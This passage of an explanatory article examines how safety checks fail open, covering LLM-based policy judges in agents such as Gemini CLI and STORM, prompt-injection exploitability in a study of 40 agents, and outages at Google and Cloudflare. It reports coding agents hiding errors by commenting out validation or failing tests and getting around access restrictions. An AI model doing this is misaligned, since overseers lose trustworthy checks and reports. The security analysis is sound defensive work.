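Cisco gives a reason to block actions when the gateway sends an unusable reply. The gateway is probably misconfigured, and blocking would make the problem impossible to ignore. Even so, Cisco recommends allowing the action on developers' laptops, on build servers and in production systems that need only best-effort protection. It recommends blocking on unusable replies in stricter production systems, and on both kinds of failure only in regulated systems that serve several customers and cannot miss an inspection. Agents in those regulated systems stop working even during a short gateway restart, so Cisco tells operators to set up an immediate alert for when the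 gateway goes down.

DefenseClaw also has an older setting, `claude_code.fail_mode`, which defaults to `closed`. The hook scripts ignore it. An operator who finds it in the configuration file could easily conclude that the hooks block actions on failure, when they actually allow them. Cisco warns about this in its documentation and labels the setting in its editor, but operators can still change it there.

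The developer cdot65 publishes hooks that connect Cursor to Prisma AIRS, a scanning service from the security company Palo Alto Networks. The hooks let text through on any error, including a missing configuration file, an unreachable service, invalid JSON input or an unforeseen exception. cdot65's *Design Decisions* calls scanning "a guardrail, not a gate" and defends this behavior by arguing that infrastructure problems should never block a developer's work.

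This is convincing when the scanner only records what it finds and blocks nothing, which is the mode cdot65 suggests starting in. An outage then loses only some records. Once a team turns on blocking, an outage also lets through prompts that the scanner would have stopped. Some of the errors on the list can also last a long time. A missing configuration file turns the scanner off until somebody restores it, and invalid JSON silently disabled other Cursor hooks on Windows.

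cdot65 also publishes a Prisma AIRS plugin for OpenClaw, and this one fails closed by default. The part that guards tool calls works roughly like this, according to cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide*:

```javascript
// The scan has raised an exception
if (config.failClosed) {
  return { block: true, blockReason: "security scan failed. Try again later." };
}
return;   // the tool call goes ahead
```

The user sees a message that the scan failed. The plugin can also store a failed scan under its own category, `scan-failure`, and mark every type of threat as not detected. Later code can then block the action without falsely reporting an attack.

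The plugin will not start with fail-closed turned on in its "probabilistic" mode, where the AI model controls whether a scan runs. If the model skipped the scan during an outage, the plugin would have no scan error to act on.

cdot65 doesn't explain why the two products have opposite defaults. One possible reason is that the Cursor hooks scan prompts and replies while a developer is at the keyboard, whereas the OpenClaw plugin also guards the tool calls of an agent that may be working unattended.

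### STORM approves anything that doesn't start with "No"

A dedicated scanner returns its verdict in fixed fields, whereas a general-purpose language model returns text that the program has to interpret.

STORM, a research tool that writes articles in the style of Wikipedia, asks a model whether the user's topic is appropriate. The prompt requests either "Yes." or "No." with the number of a reason. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, show how STORM reads the reply. In simplified form, the code does this:

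```python
try:
    reply = ask_model(prompt)
    if reply.startswith("No"):
        return explain_refusal(reply)
except Exception:
    return "Sorry, the input is inappropriate."
return "Approved"
```

STORM's exception handler fails closed, so a broken connection causes the program to reject the topic. But if the model replies, the program approves the topic unless the reply begins with exactly "No". A lowercase "no" counts as approval, and so does "Sorry, I can't help with that." Models are most likely to refuse in this way when a topic is objectionable, so STORM may approve some of the topics it most needs to reject. The test can also reject acceptable topics, because "Nothing wrong with this topic" begins with "No".

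The program could instead approve only if the reply is "Yes." and refuse everything else. If the reply were worded strangely, a user with a harmless topic would have to try again. The email assistant's list of approved recipients worked the same way.

The coding agent Codewhale also searches a model's reply for a short marker for code and, if it finds one, runs the code as Python. In one test, a model refused a harmful request but mentioned the marker in its explanation, and Codewhale ran two fragments of the explanation as a program.

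### Five ways to allow in Gemini CLI

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, has an optional policy enforcer. Before the agent uses a tool, the enforcer asks a model whether the call complies with a security policy. The model must answer allow, deny or ask the user. This Python sketch shows the main paths through the code:

```python
def judge(tool_call, policy):
    try:
        reply = ask_model(tool_call, policy)
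    except Exception:
        return "ALLOW"                  # the request failed
    if not reply:
        return "ALLOW"                  # the reply was empty
    try:
        return parse(reply).decision    # allow, deny or ask the user
    except ValueError:
        return "ALLOW"                  # the reply made no sense
```

The real code has six return paths, and Weng and colleagues found that five of them allow the call. The enforcer can deny a call only if the model returns a reply the program can parse. If a tool has no policy, the enforcer still queries the model, but with an empty policy.

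Gemini CLI has two later guards that block a tool call if a checker raises an exception. Either would have caught these failures, but the enforcer turns each one into an ordinary `ALLOW` before it reaches the guards. `find_problems` in the email assistant hid network errors in the same way, though its caller, unlike Gemini CLI's guards, would have mishandled those errors anyway.

The enforcer is off by default, which limits how many people this affects, but users who turn it on presumably want its protection.

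### A study of 496 model calls

Both examples come from Weng and colleagues' study of 40 popular open-source agents with a total of 13.4 million lines of code, including Codex, OpenHands and OpenClaw. The researchers found 496 places where the agents call a language model and act on the reply. They wanted to know which rules each agent should enforce around the call and which it does enforce.

A missing check leaves no trace in the code, and someone who reads the code first may come to accept its omissions. The researchers therefore divided the work among four AI agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

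1. The first agent read the code and described what each call had to achieve, without mentioning how the program did it.
2. The second saw only this description. It listed the rules the program ought to enforce, for example that the model may choose only a tool that the program offered.
3. The third saw only the code, and listed the rules the program did enforce.
4. The fourth compared the two lists.

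Three of the paper's authors reviewed the work, making 17,428 judgments. Two of them judged each item separately, and the third settled disagreements. They agreed closely, with scores of at least 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the two largest steps, they checked random samples. Another team might still have written somewhat different rules, since what a program should check is partly a matter of opinion.

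The second agent's list contained 2,699 rules after review, and the programs failed to fully enforce 1,697 of them (63%). For most of those 1,697 rules, the program checked for the problem, but only in some cases. The programs had code checks both before and after 82% of the calls, but only 5.3% of the calls had every rule they needed.

The programs were better at recovering from errors than at rejecting bad replies. The researchers counted 479 rules for handling errors and retrying, but only 114 that checked a value against a permitted list or range. They also found that calls influencing the program's next step were no better protected than other calls.

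### What the 146 "fail-open" gaps include

Weng and colleagues classified 146 of the gaps as "fail-open handling", in which the program should have rejected an invalid reply but instead used a default value or passed the failure on as a normal result. They found such gaps in 30 of the 40 agents. Of the 130 most direct conflicts, where the program permits exactly what the rule forbids, 57 (44%) were fail-open handling.

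This category is broader than safety checks that fail open, and some of its defaults are harmless. The paper's example comes from JARVIS, an assistant that uses other AI models as tools. If the model's reply does not contain "yes", JARVIS makes no tool call. It has accepted an invalid reply but does nothing, which would be failing closed if the action were a protected one.

Most of the 496 calls write text, summarize conversations or choose the next tool, and are not safety checks. In 50 places across 17 agents, the program asks the model to judge or grade something and uses the answer to decide what to do next. Some of these calls ask whether a step succeeded rather than whether the program should allow it. The number of safety checks that fail open must therefore be smaller than 146, but the paper does not give it.

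### How many could an attacker use?

Weng and colleagues then checked by hand whether each gap could do harm, meaning that a bad reply could reach code that would act on it. The bad reply could result from text an attacker had planted for the model to read or from the model's own mistake. They classed 290 of the 1,697 gaps as exploitable, including only 23 of the 146 fail-open gaps.

Even this smaller number overstates the danger from the handlers, because when an attacker can exploit a model's output, the researchers count every gap on that output as exploitable, including gaps that play no part in the attack. They therefore went through the 290 again to check how enforcing the missing rule would affect the attack.

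| Type of gap | Gaps | Exploitable | Enforcing the rule stops the attack | Enforcing the rule narrows the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-open handling | 146 | 23 | 0 | 1 |
| Running an action without checking that it was on offer | 138 | 26 | 19 | 4 |
| Checking on the main path only | 101 | 30 | 0 | 23 |
| Accepting content without checking it | 253 | 81 | 11 | 9 |
| All ten types, and a few others | 1,697 | 290 | 48 | 66 |

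The missing rule on fail-open handling was on the attack's path in only one case, and enforcing it would have narrowed that attack but not stopped it. This is probably because attacks usually produce valid replies. If text hidden on a web page persuades a model to request a dangerous tool, the model will normally format the request correctly, so the code for invalid replies never runs. Checking whether the model had been offered the tool would stop many more attacks.

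The result is reassuring about planted text but much less informative about checks that break. The researchers tested what happens when a bad reply arrives, but a filter that is down or too slow sends no reply. They also excluded faults in parsing and retry code that all of a program's outputs share, which is a natural place for a handler that fails open. Gaps that require a non-default setting were excluded too, which would seem to rule out Gemini CLI's enforcer and any other safety check that a user has to turn on. Unlike the earlier steps, this screening had no second reviewer, and the researchers describe the 290 as a lower bound.

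Several of the successful attacks did not involve errors. Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, has a policy engine that correctly denied a harmful click in every test run. But the code that performs the clicks never reads the engine's decision, and the attack succeeded in four runs out of five. The email assistant ignored refusals in the same way.

Weng and colleagues traced the 114 gaps that mattered to an attack to 60 underlying faults, and showed in tests that 38 of them could cause harm. For 15 of the other 22, the program had no protection of its own, and the attack failed only because the model or the service running it refused to produce the harmful reply. The researchers ran these tests only with DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash, so another model might have behaved differently. A developer who replaces an agent's model could lose this protection without changing the agent's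 code.

The researchers also wrote a patch for each of the 38 faults, and the patches ranged from one line to 366. Every patch stopped the original attack, and 23 fixed the fault completely. Fixing many of the others requires judging what a text means, which a simple rule in code cannot do.

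## Why do reviewers and tests miss this code?

Many of the faulty handlers described so far were in popular open-source projects, where anyone could read them, and gptme even had a test that required the faulty behaviour. Studies show that tests rarely exercise error-handling code and that reviewers tend to miss security defects that depend on code outside the lines they are reading. Two other explanations rest mostly on reasoning: a handler that fails open looks like careful work, and people seldom complain when a program allows something it should have refused.

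### A handler looks like careful work

Suppose `find_problems` in the email assistant had no handler at first, and the assistant crashed whenever the content filter's server was down. A programmer submits this fix, in which a minus sign marks each removed line and a plus sign each new one:

```diff
 def find_problems(text):
-    reply = requests.post(FILTER_URL, json={"text": text}, timeout=5)
-    return reply.json().get("problems", [])
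+    try:
+        reply = requests.post(FILTER_URL, json={"text": text}, timeout=5)
+        return reply.json().get("problems", [])
+    except Exception:
+        return []
```

On many teams, a second programmer must approve each change, but this reviewer usually sees only the changed lines and a few around them. The fix stops a real crash, and it would be correct in a lot of other code. If the function suggested email addresses as the user typed, for example, it should return an empty list during an outage. To see the fault, the reviewer has to know that `send_email`, which may be in another file, treats an email as clean when the list is empty.

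No study seems to have tested whether reviewers find such handlers reassuring, but there is evidence about which kinds of security defects reviewers miss. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied Chromium OS, a large open-source operating system whose developers must have every change reviewed. They used about 405,000 code reviews and the project's bug tracker to identify 516 reviews in which somebody caught a security defect and 374 in which reviewers approved a change that introduced one.

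Reviewers were better at catching defects they could recognize from a few lines, such as a call to an unsafe function or a wrongly calculated buffer size. They more often missed defects that appear only when the code runs, such as poor input validation, and those that require understanding a larger part of the program, such as mistakes in managing logins. A handler that fails open has both properties, since it does harm only during a fault and only because of what its caller does with the result.

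That last step is an inference, because Paul and colleagues had no category for handlers that bypass safety checks. They found the defects that reviewers caught by searching review comments for 105 security terms, and they grouped mishandled exceptional conditions with crashes and denial of service. A comment such as "this returns true on error" would have matched only if it also contained a word like "permission" or "bypass".

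In the same study, reviewers were less likely to catch a defect when a change touched many directories, and more likely when the review took longer. The researchers were surprised to find that reviewers who had done more reviews missed more defects. Reviewers were also more likely to catch a defect in a bug fix than in other changes, which counts against the example above. These are correlations from a single project, so they do not show that slower reviews would catch more defects.

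Reviewers may also rarely raise security. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (2024) summarizes a study by Alfadel and others of ten popular JavaScript projects, in which only a small fraction of proposed changes led to a discussion of a security problem. When a reviewer raised one, the developers usually fixed it during the review. This suggests that noticing a defect is harder than persuading someone to fix it, although most of the changes may have had no security problem to find.

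### Tests rarely make the check fail

A programmer who tests the content filter will naturally try one harmless email and one that contains a secret:

```python
def test_clean_text_is_sent():
    with patch("assistant.find_problems", return_value=[]):
        assert send_email("ana", "bo@example.com", "Hello") == "sent"

def test_secret_is_blocked():
    with patch("assistant.find_problems", return_value=["password"]):
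        assert send_email("ana", "bo@example.com", "pw: 1234") == "refused: content"
```

`patch` temporarily replaces `find_problems` with a stand-in that returns a fixed answer, so the tests are fast and do not need the filter's server. (Another stand-in, not shown, keeps `mail.send` from sending real email.) Both tests pass, but the stand-in never raises an exception, and it replaces the function that contains the faulty handler, so the tests never run that handler. A programmer can make a stand-in raise an exception instead, but only after thinking of that case.

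These tests would also pass on a computer with no database, because the rate limiter and the permission check fail open. If those checks failed closed, both tests would fail, and the programmer would have to provide a database or a stand-in.

Testing by hand has the same weakness. The Cursor user on Windows tested the hook with a well-formed sample, and the hook worked because the sample lacked the invisible character that broke it in real use.

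In *Exceptional Behaviors*, Hora and Fraser (2026) ran the test suites of 25 Python projects, including the Requests library and parts of Python itself, and recorded every exception, including those that a handler caught before they reached the test. Of the 5,372 methods (functions that belong to a class or module) that the tests ran, 21.4% raised an exception at least once. In a typical method that did, one call in ten raised an exception. One method in the code checker Pylint raised an exception in only one of about 1.28 million calls.

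These figures are only a rough guide to how well programmers test for faults. Some of the methods that never raised an exception may be unable to raise one. Other methods raise exceptions as part of normal operation. For example, one Pylint method uses an exception to end a loop, and it raised one in all 3,618 calls. The study also did not record whether the tests checked what the program did after an exception.

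Hora and Fraser also summarize earlier research, which also found that developers mostly test expected behaviour. In one study of Java projects, 39% had no tests dedicated to exceptions. In another, 13% of all tests may trigger exceptional behaviour. Expected behaviour is simpler to test. An experiment found that more expert developers were less inclined to test only expected behaviour, but they still tended to do so.

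Safety checks often rely on outside services, whose faults are particularly hard to reproduce. A test that depends on a database being unavailable may pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code, and developers dislike such tests because they cannot trust the result.

### What coverage reports hide

Many teams measure line coverage, the percentage of a program's lines that run during its tests. This percentage can be high even when some handlers never run, because handlers are a small part of most programs.

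Lima, Rocha and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries*, measured this in 27 Java libraries, most of them more than eleven years old and maintained by the Apache Software Foundation. They counted instructions, which are smaller units than lines. In the median library, tests ran 82% of all instructions but only 45% of those inside `catch` blocks. Ordinary coverage tools do not report the two separately, so the researchers had to write their own. The gap varied widely, as these five libraries show:

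| Library | Purpose | All code | Inside `try` | Inside `catch` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons DBCP | Manages database connections | 70% | 92% | 3% |
| Commons Compress | Reads and writes archives | 85% | 86% | 18% |
| Commons IO | Handles files and streams | 90% | 91% | 18% |
| Gson | Converts Java objects to JSON | 84% | 83% | 47% |
| Commons Lang | General utilities | 96% | 93% | 82% |

DBCP is the most worrying of these because losing a connection is routine for a database library. Its tests ran nearly all the code that might fail but almost none of the code that handles failures.

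Lima and colleagues also made 12,331 deliberate changes to the libraries' error handling, one at a time, and ran the tests after each. The tests detected 68% of the changes, a more encouraging result. More than half of the changes deleted a `throw` statement, Java's equivalent of `raise`, and a test can often detect that by supplying bad input, without making any service fail. Only about 100 changes added a handler that concealed exceptions. These are the closest to the faults discussed here, and the tests detected roughly four in five of them.

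But this method measures whether tests detect a change from what the program does now. If a handler already fails open and a test asserts that it should, as in gptme, that test will pass with the fault and fail when somebody corrects it.

Even full coverage says little about a handler that fails open. This test makes the filter unreachable:

```python
def test_filter_outage():
    with patch("assistant.requests.post", side_effect=ConnectionError):
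        send_email("ana", "bo@example.com", "Hello")   # must not crash
```

The handler in `find_problems` runs, so the coverage report counts its lines as tested. The email goes out unchecked, but the test passes as long as the program doesn't crash. A programmer adding an assertion might well write `== "sent"`, since the text is harmless and the other test with "Hello" has the same expected result. The test would then fail if someone fixed the handler to block unchecked emails.

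Some faults share a line with code that runs normally, so line coverage doesn't show whether they have been tested. A coverage report marks the line with `reply.json().get("problems", [])` as covered after one normal reply from the filter, even if no test has ever left out the `problems` field.

### 48 catastrophic failures

The best-known evidence that simple tests of error handling are worthwhile comes from Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*. They studied five widely used systems that store or process data across many computers: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. They randomly sampled 198 serious failures that users had reported in the projects' issue trackers since 2010. The team read the discussions, logs and fixes for each failure, and reproduced 73 of them.

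In 48 of the 198 cases, all or most users lost access to the system or their data. The researchers called these failures catastrophic. In 92% of them, the system had detected an error it could have survived and then handled it wrongly. Among the less serious failures, the figure was only 25%. The 48 catastrophic failures break down as follows:

- 25%: the handler ignored the error or only logged it
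- 8%: a broad handler shut down the whole system because of an exception that did not justify it
- 2%: the handler was unfinished and contained a note such as "TODO"
- 23%: the handler had a mistake specific to that system, which any test that ran it would have exposed
- 34%: the handler had a more complex mistake
- 8%: error handling was not at fault

The first four groups add up to 58%, the share that simple tests of the error-handling code could have caught. In one case from the first group, an exception interrupted HBase while it was splitting a large table in two. HBase had already removed the record of the old table, and the new tables did not exist yet. The handler logged the error and carried on, and the data was lost. This handler has the same form as the one around the email assistant's permission test.

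In all but one case, the programmers had written code to detect the error, but the researchers say the handling was often simply sloppy. The faults had also got past the projects' existing tests and tools. Yuan and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the three simplest patterns and ran it on nine systems whose developers already used other bug-finding tools. It reported 121 new bugs and 379 bad practices. Developers had fixed or confirmed 143 of these.

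The study covered crashes, lost data and other visible failures, so its percentages do not apply to safety checks that let something through. Checks that fail open are probably harder to test in one respect. Testing a faulty handler that crashes a system or destroys data tends to make the damage obvious, but one that returns `True` runs without any sign of trouble. A test will expose that handler only if the test asserts that the program refused the action.

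The sample also contained only failures that users had noticed and reported. The researchers sorted these into six categories by symptom, such as a crash, a hang or a wrong result, and none of the categories was unauthorized access. Unauthorized access could have counted as a wrong result, but only if someone had noticed it.

### Wrong permissions bring few complaints

Saltzer and Schroeder argued that people report wrong refusals but not wrong permissions. The same applies to broken checks, and the difference can be large. Suppose a permission check handles 10,000 requests a day, 1% of them from people without permission, and a bug makes it raise an exception on a random 1% of requests, or 100 a day. About 99 of those 100 come from people who have permission.

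Suppose a permission check throws an error for 100 people a day, 99 of whom should be allowed in. If the check fails closed, the program wrongly refuses those 99 people, and some of them will contact support within hours. If it fails open, the 99 notice nothing, and the one person who gets in without permission has no reason to report it. An operator who reviewed 20 of that day's 100 decisions at random would have an 80% chance of finding no mistake.

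Over time, a team that relies on complaints will therefore tend to correct the checks that fail closed and leave those that fail open.

The relevant log entries are also easy to miss. Yuan and colleagues reproduced failures with the smallest workload that would trigger them, and the median failure produced 824 log messages, not counting those from starting and stopping the system. The logs usually contained the events that caused the failure, but most of the other messages were routine.

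This argument is persuasive, but no study seems to have compared how quickly people report the two kinds of fault. The closest available figures appear to be evidence against it. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) collected 547 safety failures that users of AI coding tools reported on GitHub. An agent got around an access restriction in 100 of them and wrongly refused a legitimate request in only 12.

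The comparison is not a fair test, though. The researchers were looking for safety failures and discarded ordinary bugs with no operational impact, which may have removed many complaints about refusals. They also did not know how often either event went unreported. And an agent that breaks out of its permitted folder often leaves visible changes, such as edited files in another project. The figures do show that users complain about wrongly granted permissions when they can see the effects, which is a reason to make those effects visible.

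### Is AI-written code worse?

AI agents now write a large share of new code, so it matters whether they handle errors worse than people do. *AIRA* makes the most direct comparison. It introduces a scanner for code that hides failures and uses it to compare 955 files that AI agents had written or changed with 955 files that showed no sign of AI involvement. The two groups matched in programming language and file size, and the second group had no more than four files from any one project.

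The scanner recorded 263 exception-handling failures in the AI files and 185 in the human ones, or about 42% more in the AI files. Problems of all kinds that it rated as severe were 1.8 times as common in the AI files, and were more common there in each of the three languages. The human files, however, had more faults in background tasks, and several other types of problem were about equally common in both groups.

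This result calls for caution because the author tested his own hypothesis with his own scanner, and the two groups may have contained different kinds of software. The result also depends on the sample. In an earlier comparison of 600 files, severe problems in Python were about equally common in AI and human code, but in the larger comparison they were more than twice as common in AI code. Most importantly, the scanner detects patterns such as a broad handler that swallows exceptions, but it does not determine whether the surrounding code is a safety check. The study therefore suggests that AI-written code contains more risky handlers, but nobody seems to have measured whether its safety checks fail open more often.

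Broader comparisons do not settle the matter. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) ran standard code checkers on human and AI-written programs. In Python, the human code had more total defects than code from ChatGPT or DeepSeek, but fewer than code from Qwen. Those totals include many style and structure problems unrelated to exceptions.

There is better evidence that agents leave error handling untested. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 4,882 pull requests that five coding agents had submitted to Java and Python projects. About half of those that changed the program itself did not change its tests. For a smaller group of accepted pull requests whose code they could run, they measured which new lines the tests ran. In Python, the tests missed 81% of the lines classed as `try` and `catch` code. In Java, they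 missed 86%, but that figure is based on only 43 lines.

Much of the agents' other Python code was also untested, including 63% of assignments and 71% of `return` statements, so error handling was only somewhat less tested than the rest. When an agent's new tests failed to improve coverage of its own Python changes, they usually ran other code instead. The study did not compare agents with human developers, and its figures can't be compared with those of Lima and colleagues, because they measured whole libraries that people had maintained for many years.

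An agent can also remove a check altogether. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a case in which a user asked an agent to fix mismatched data types. The agent commented out the broken validation code and left "TODO" notes in its place, which stopped both the error messages and the validation. It later wrote that it had been taking shortcuts. The researchers found 13 cases in which an agent hid an error or a failing test instead of fixing the cause. Because they started from users' complaints, this count doesn't measure how often agents do this, and it leaves out cases that nobody noticed.

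Teams increasingly use AI models to review code as well, but a small experiment in *AIRA* raises doubts about whether they catch these faults. A language model was given three files in which the scanner had reported 22 types of problem. It agreed about five and passed the code on the other 17. *AIRA* concludes that the model overlooked the faults, but some of the scanner's reports may have been false alarms, and no independent reviewer decided which was right. The experiment also used only one model, so it is weak evidence of how well others would do.

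## When is allowing on error the right choice?

A reviewer may understand that a handler fails open and still be right to approve it. A check that fails closed can do more harm during a single fault than it prevents in normal use, as outages at Google and Cloudflare showed in 2025. The right choice depends on how likely the system is to wrongly allow or wrongly block something, how much harm each mistake would do, and whether an attacker can cause the error.

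### A blank field stops Google Cloud

Requests to Google Cloud pass through a program called Service Control, which checks that each one is authorized and within the customer's quota. On 29 May 2025, Google added a new quota check. Its code would crash on a policy with blank fields, but nobody noticed because no policy had yet made that code run. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the database. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again.

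*Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report in full. It is a status page from Ventrata, a company whose online checkout and payments had problems that day. Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished switching off the new check within 40. In one of the largest regions, recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes because the restarting copies of Service Control all read from the same database at once and overloaded it. The outage also took down Google's status page, so the first public notice came about an hour late.

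ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* reports that the disruption lasted about seven hours and affected other companies, including OpenAI, Shopify and Mailchimp.

The new check had no error handling, so the fault stopped everything after it, as an uncaught exception would in the email assistant. Customers far below their quotas got the same error as customers far above them. According to Google's first analysis, quoted in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, the company recovered by bypassing the quota check, which means engineers made it fail open by hand. A handler could have done the same immediately, though some customers would have exceeded their quotas for a while.

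Google promised to divide Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that it can still serve requests when a check breaks. This is easy to defend for quotas but would be much harder to defend for authorization, where letting unchecked requests through could give strangers access to a customer's data. Google did not say whether the promise covers both.

### Cloudflare's bot detection takes websites down

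Cloudflare estimates that about a fifth of all websites use its services. It relays their traffic and filters out attacks. One of its modules scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot, and customers can use the score to block bots.

On 18 November 2025, a database change more than doubled the number of entries in a file that this module reads. The module normally used about 60 entries and had room for 200. When the new file exceeded that limit, the program stopped with an error, which blocked the traffic that the module was supposed to score. Visitors to many websites saw error pages for about three hours, intermittently at first.

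Cloudflare (2025) reported that, for customers on an older version of its software, the module instead gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots turned away many real visitors, while websites that did not use it were unaffected. This was arguably the better way to fail, because the fault affected only customers who had asked for the check.

Cloudflare's login service, Access, also broke that day. Everyone whose login failed saw an error page, and none of them reached the application. People who had already logged in could carry on. Refusing was the right response here, because the customers had put those applications behind a login to keep strangers out.

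Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare's engineers switched off an internal testing tool as part of work to strengthen its firewall against a serious flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. This triggered an old bug in the code that applies firewall rules. For about 25 minutes, websites accounting for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned only errors. Cloudflare (2025) called its handling of such faults "incorrectly applied hard-fail logic" and promised to replace it. If a configuration file is corrupt, the new code will log the error and either use settings known to be good or pass traffic without a score. Some services will probably let customers choose whether to fail open or closed.

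The December case is harder to judge than the one in November. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) presents the choice between failing open and failing closed as one of many trade-offs between security and reliability. Without the firewall, vulnerable websites would have stayed online for those 25 minutes, but exposed to attacks on a flaw that had just become public. A shop with no React code would surely prefer to stay online, while a hospital with a vulnerable patient portal might prefer the error page.

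### When refusing is the dangerous choice

The usual advice to refuse on error assumes that refusing is safe. Massacci's *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* traces this assumption to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, in which nearly all the examples concern people reading information. If a system refuses such a request, the person still has the information they had before, and nobody is worse off.

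Massacci points out that this reasoning fails when software controls a physical object. Someone who asks to override the controls of a heater or an aircraft usually does so because the machine is already malfunctioning, and a refusal leaves it that way. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, a flood of hostile traffic cut off a heating system's internet connection. The system kept restarting to restore the connection, and eventually the heating shut down. Workers had to disconnect the system by hand. Massacci also cites the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which pilots struggled to regain control from anti-stall software that was acting on faulty sensor data.

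Both examples show that refusing is sometimes a decision to let a dangerous process continue. But neither involves a permission check that crashed, so they do not show that such a check should fail open. Massacci does not want to give everyone control, since a remote override that could save an aircraft could also help a terrorist crash it.

Refusing on error can also weaken security, because people find a way around it. During Cloudflare's November outage, some companies sent their traffic directly to their own servers to get their websites back. Aaron Turner of IANS Research, quoted in Krebs on Security (2025), said several well-known sites did this over a period of about eight hours. Those sites lost Cloudflare's firewall as well as its bot detection, and Turner warned that attackers who watch a particular shop would have noticed the change. If the bot score alone had failed open, the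 firewall would have stayed in place. Similarly, a strict hook that locks out Cursor users tempts them to turn off every hook.

A check that fails closed may prolong the fault. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), the company's plan for avoiding further outages, says that its own security systems kept staff from the tools they needed for repairs. The login page for Cloudflare's dashboard also uses Turnstile, the company's test for telling people from bots. When Turnstile was down in November, customers who were not already logged in could not change their settings to work around the outage.

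The remedy was better emergency access for staff. By spring 2026, Cloudflare had set up backup ways to authorize staff for 18 key services, and more than 200 people had practised using them. Everyone else is still refused, but the backups have to work without the systems they replace.

### Failing stale

When a check depends on a file of rules or settings, failing stale, which means keeping the last good version, is often better than failing open or closed. Cloudflare made this its first choice in 2026. Where it is impossible, the company decides case by case whether to serve traffic with reduced protection or not serve it at all. If its bot-detection module received an unreadable file today, it would keep the old one, or let traffic through if it had no old file.

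Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* similarly recommends that a program receiving implausible settings keep using the previous ones, alert its operators, and wait for a person to approve the new ones. Google accepts that a system may become too permissive as a result, provided it keeps working.

In the email assistant, the list of approved recipients could fail stale:

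```python
def refresh_rules():
    global rules, updated
    try:
        new = download_rules()
        validate(new)
    except Exception as error:
        alert("keeping the old rules: %s", error)
        return
    rules, updated = new, time.time()

def may_email(user, recipient):
    if time.time() - updated > MAX_AGE:
        raise RulesTooOld()
    return recipient in rules[user]
```

`refresh_rules` runs every few minutes. Its broad handler is harmless because the program replaces the old rules only after the new ones have passed validation. `may_email` uses the copy of the rules in memory, so a database outage does not affect it until that copy reaches its maximum age. After that, `may_email` raises an exception, and the calling function has to refuse.

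The age limit matters because permissions change. If a company makes five changes a day, a copy that is one hour old is probably still correct, but one that is a month old lacks about 150 changes, some of which may have removed people who left the company. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles is that designers should be sceptical of any scheme that remembers the results of earlier permission checks.

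Validation has to catch more than unreadable files. An empty list of blocked addresses is readable but blocks nobody. Google suggests checking for empty or truncated data, for instance by raising an alert if a new file is much smaller than the last.

Failing stale has other limits. A server that has just started has no old copy unless the program saved one to disk. A content filter cannot fail stale if the part that reads messages breaks, because its verdicts on earlier emails don't show whether a new one is safe.

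### Comparing the costs

If nothing stale will do, somebody has to choose between allowing and refusing. Massacci notes that a US government catalogue of security measures tells organizations to select an appropriate failure mode, but not how to select it. A simple comparison of expected costs helps. It needs three quantities:

- *p*, the chance that a request is harmful, given that the check has failed on it
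- *H*, the harm done by letting a harmful request through
- *D*, the cost of refusing a legitimate request

Allowing the request costs *H* if it is harmful and nothing otherwise, so on average it costs *p* × *H*. Refusing costs *D* if the request is legitimate, or (1 − *p*) × *D* on average. The program should therefore allow the request only if

*p* × *H* < (1 − *p*) × *D*

Rearranging this shows that allowing has the lower expected loss when *p* is less than *D* / (*D* + *H*). If the harm is 999 times the loss from a refusal, the program should allow requests on error only if fewer than one in 1,000 of them is harmful.

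Suppose Ana's company estimates that one email in 1,000 contains a password or other secret, and that a leaked secret costs $5,000 to deal with. It also estimates that one email in 100 is over the daily limit, and that each of these costs five cents in extra load and annoyed recipients. Refusing a legitimate email wastes $2 of somebody's time. When a check breaks at random, the company can expect these costs per email:

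| Broken check | *p* | *H* | Cost of allowing | Cost of refusing | Break-even *p* | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 0.1% | $5,000 | $5.00 | $2.00 | 0.04% | Refuse |
| Rate limit | 1% | $0.05 | $0.0005 | $1.98 | 98% | Allow |

The two checks protect the same action in the same program, but one should fail closed and the other should fail open, so a single rule for the whole assistant would be wrong for one of them.

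The estimates don't need to be precise. For the rate limit, the company could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 and still reach the same answer. For the filter, a much smaller error would change the answer. If only one email in 5,000 contained a secret, allowing would cost $1 per email and be the cheaper choice.

Sometimes *D* is so small that refusing is obviously right. The Coder Cafe's *fail open fail closed* describes a service that must approve some operations, such as reboots, on a company's machines. If the service cannot reach a system it needs for an informed decision, it rejects the request. A reboot can usually wait, and an unsafe one may interrupt other people's work.

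Another weakness of the formula is that it treats each request separately, although harm can accumulate. One request over the limit does almost no harm, but a million at once can bring down a database, as Stripe found when its limiters failed open during surges. The harm from refusals accumulates too. A shop that refuses everybody for a day loses that day's sales and may also lose customers for good.

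Some harm also outlasts the fault, like the administrator account that a stranger could create while Bambuddy's database was down. *H* should include all the damage that follows, even damage to other people. When a login check fails, the company may suffer most of the harm from refusing users, but its customers may suffer most of the harm from a leak. If the company counts only its own losses, the formula will lead it to fail open too often.

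### Why the average error rate misleads

The most common mistake is to use the wrong *p*. Suppose a content filter misses 5% of harmful messages when it works, and fails on 0.1% of all messages. If it fails open and the faults are random, the share of harmful messages that get through is

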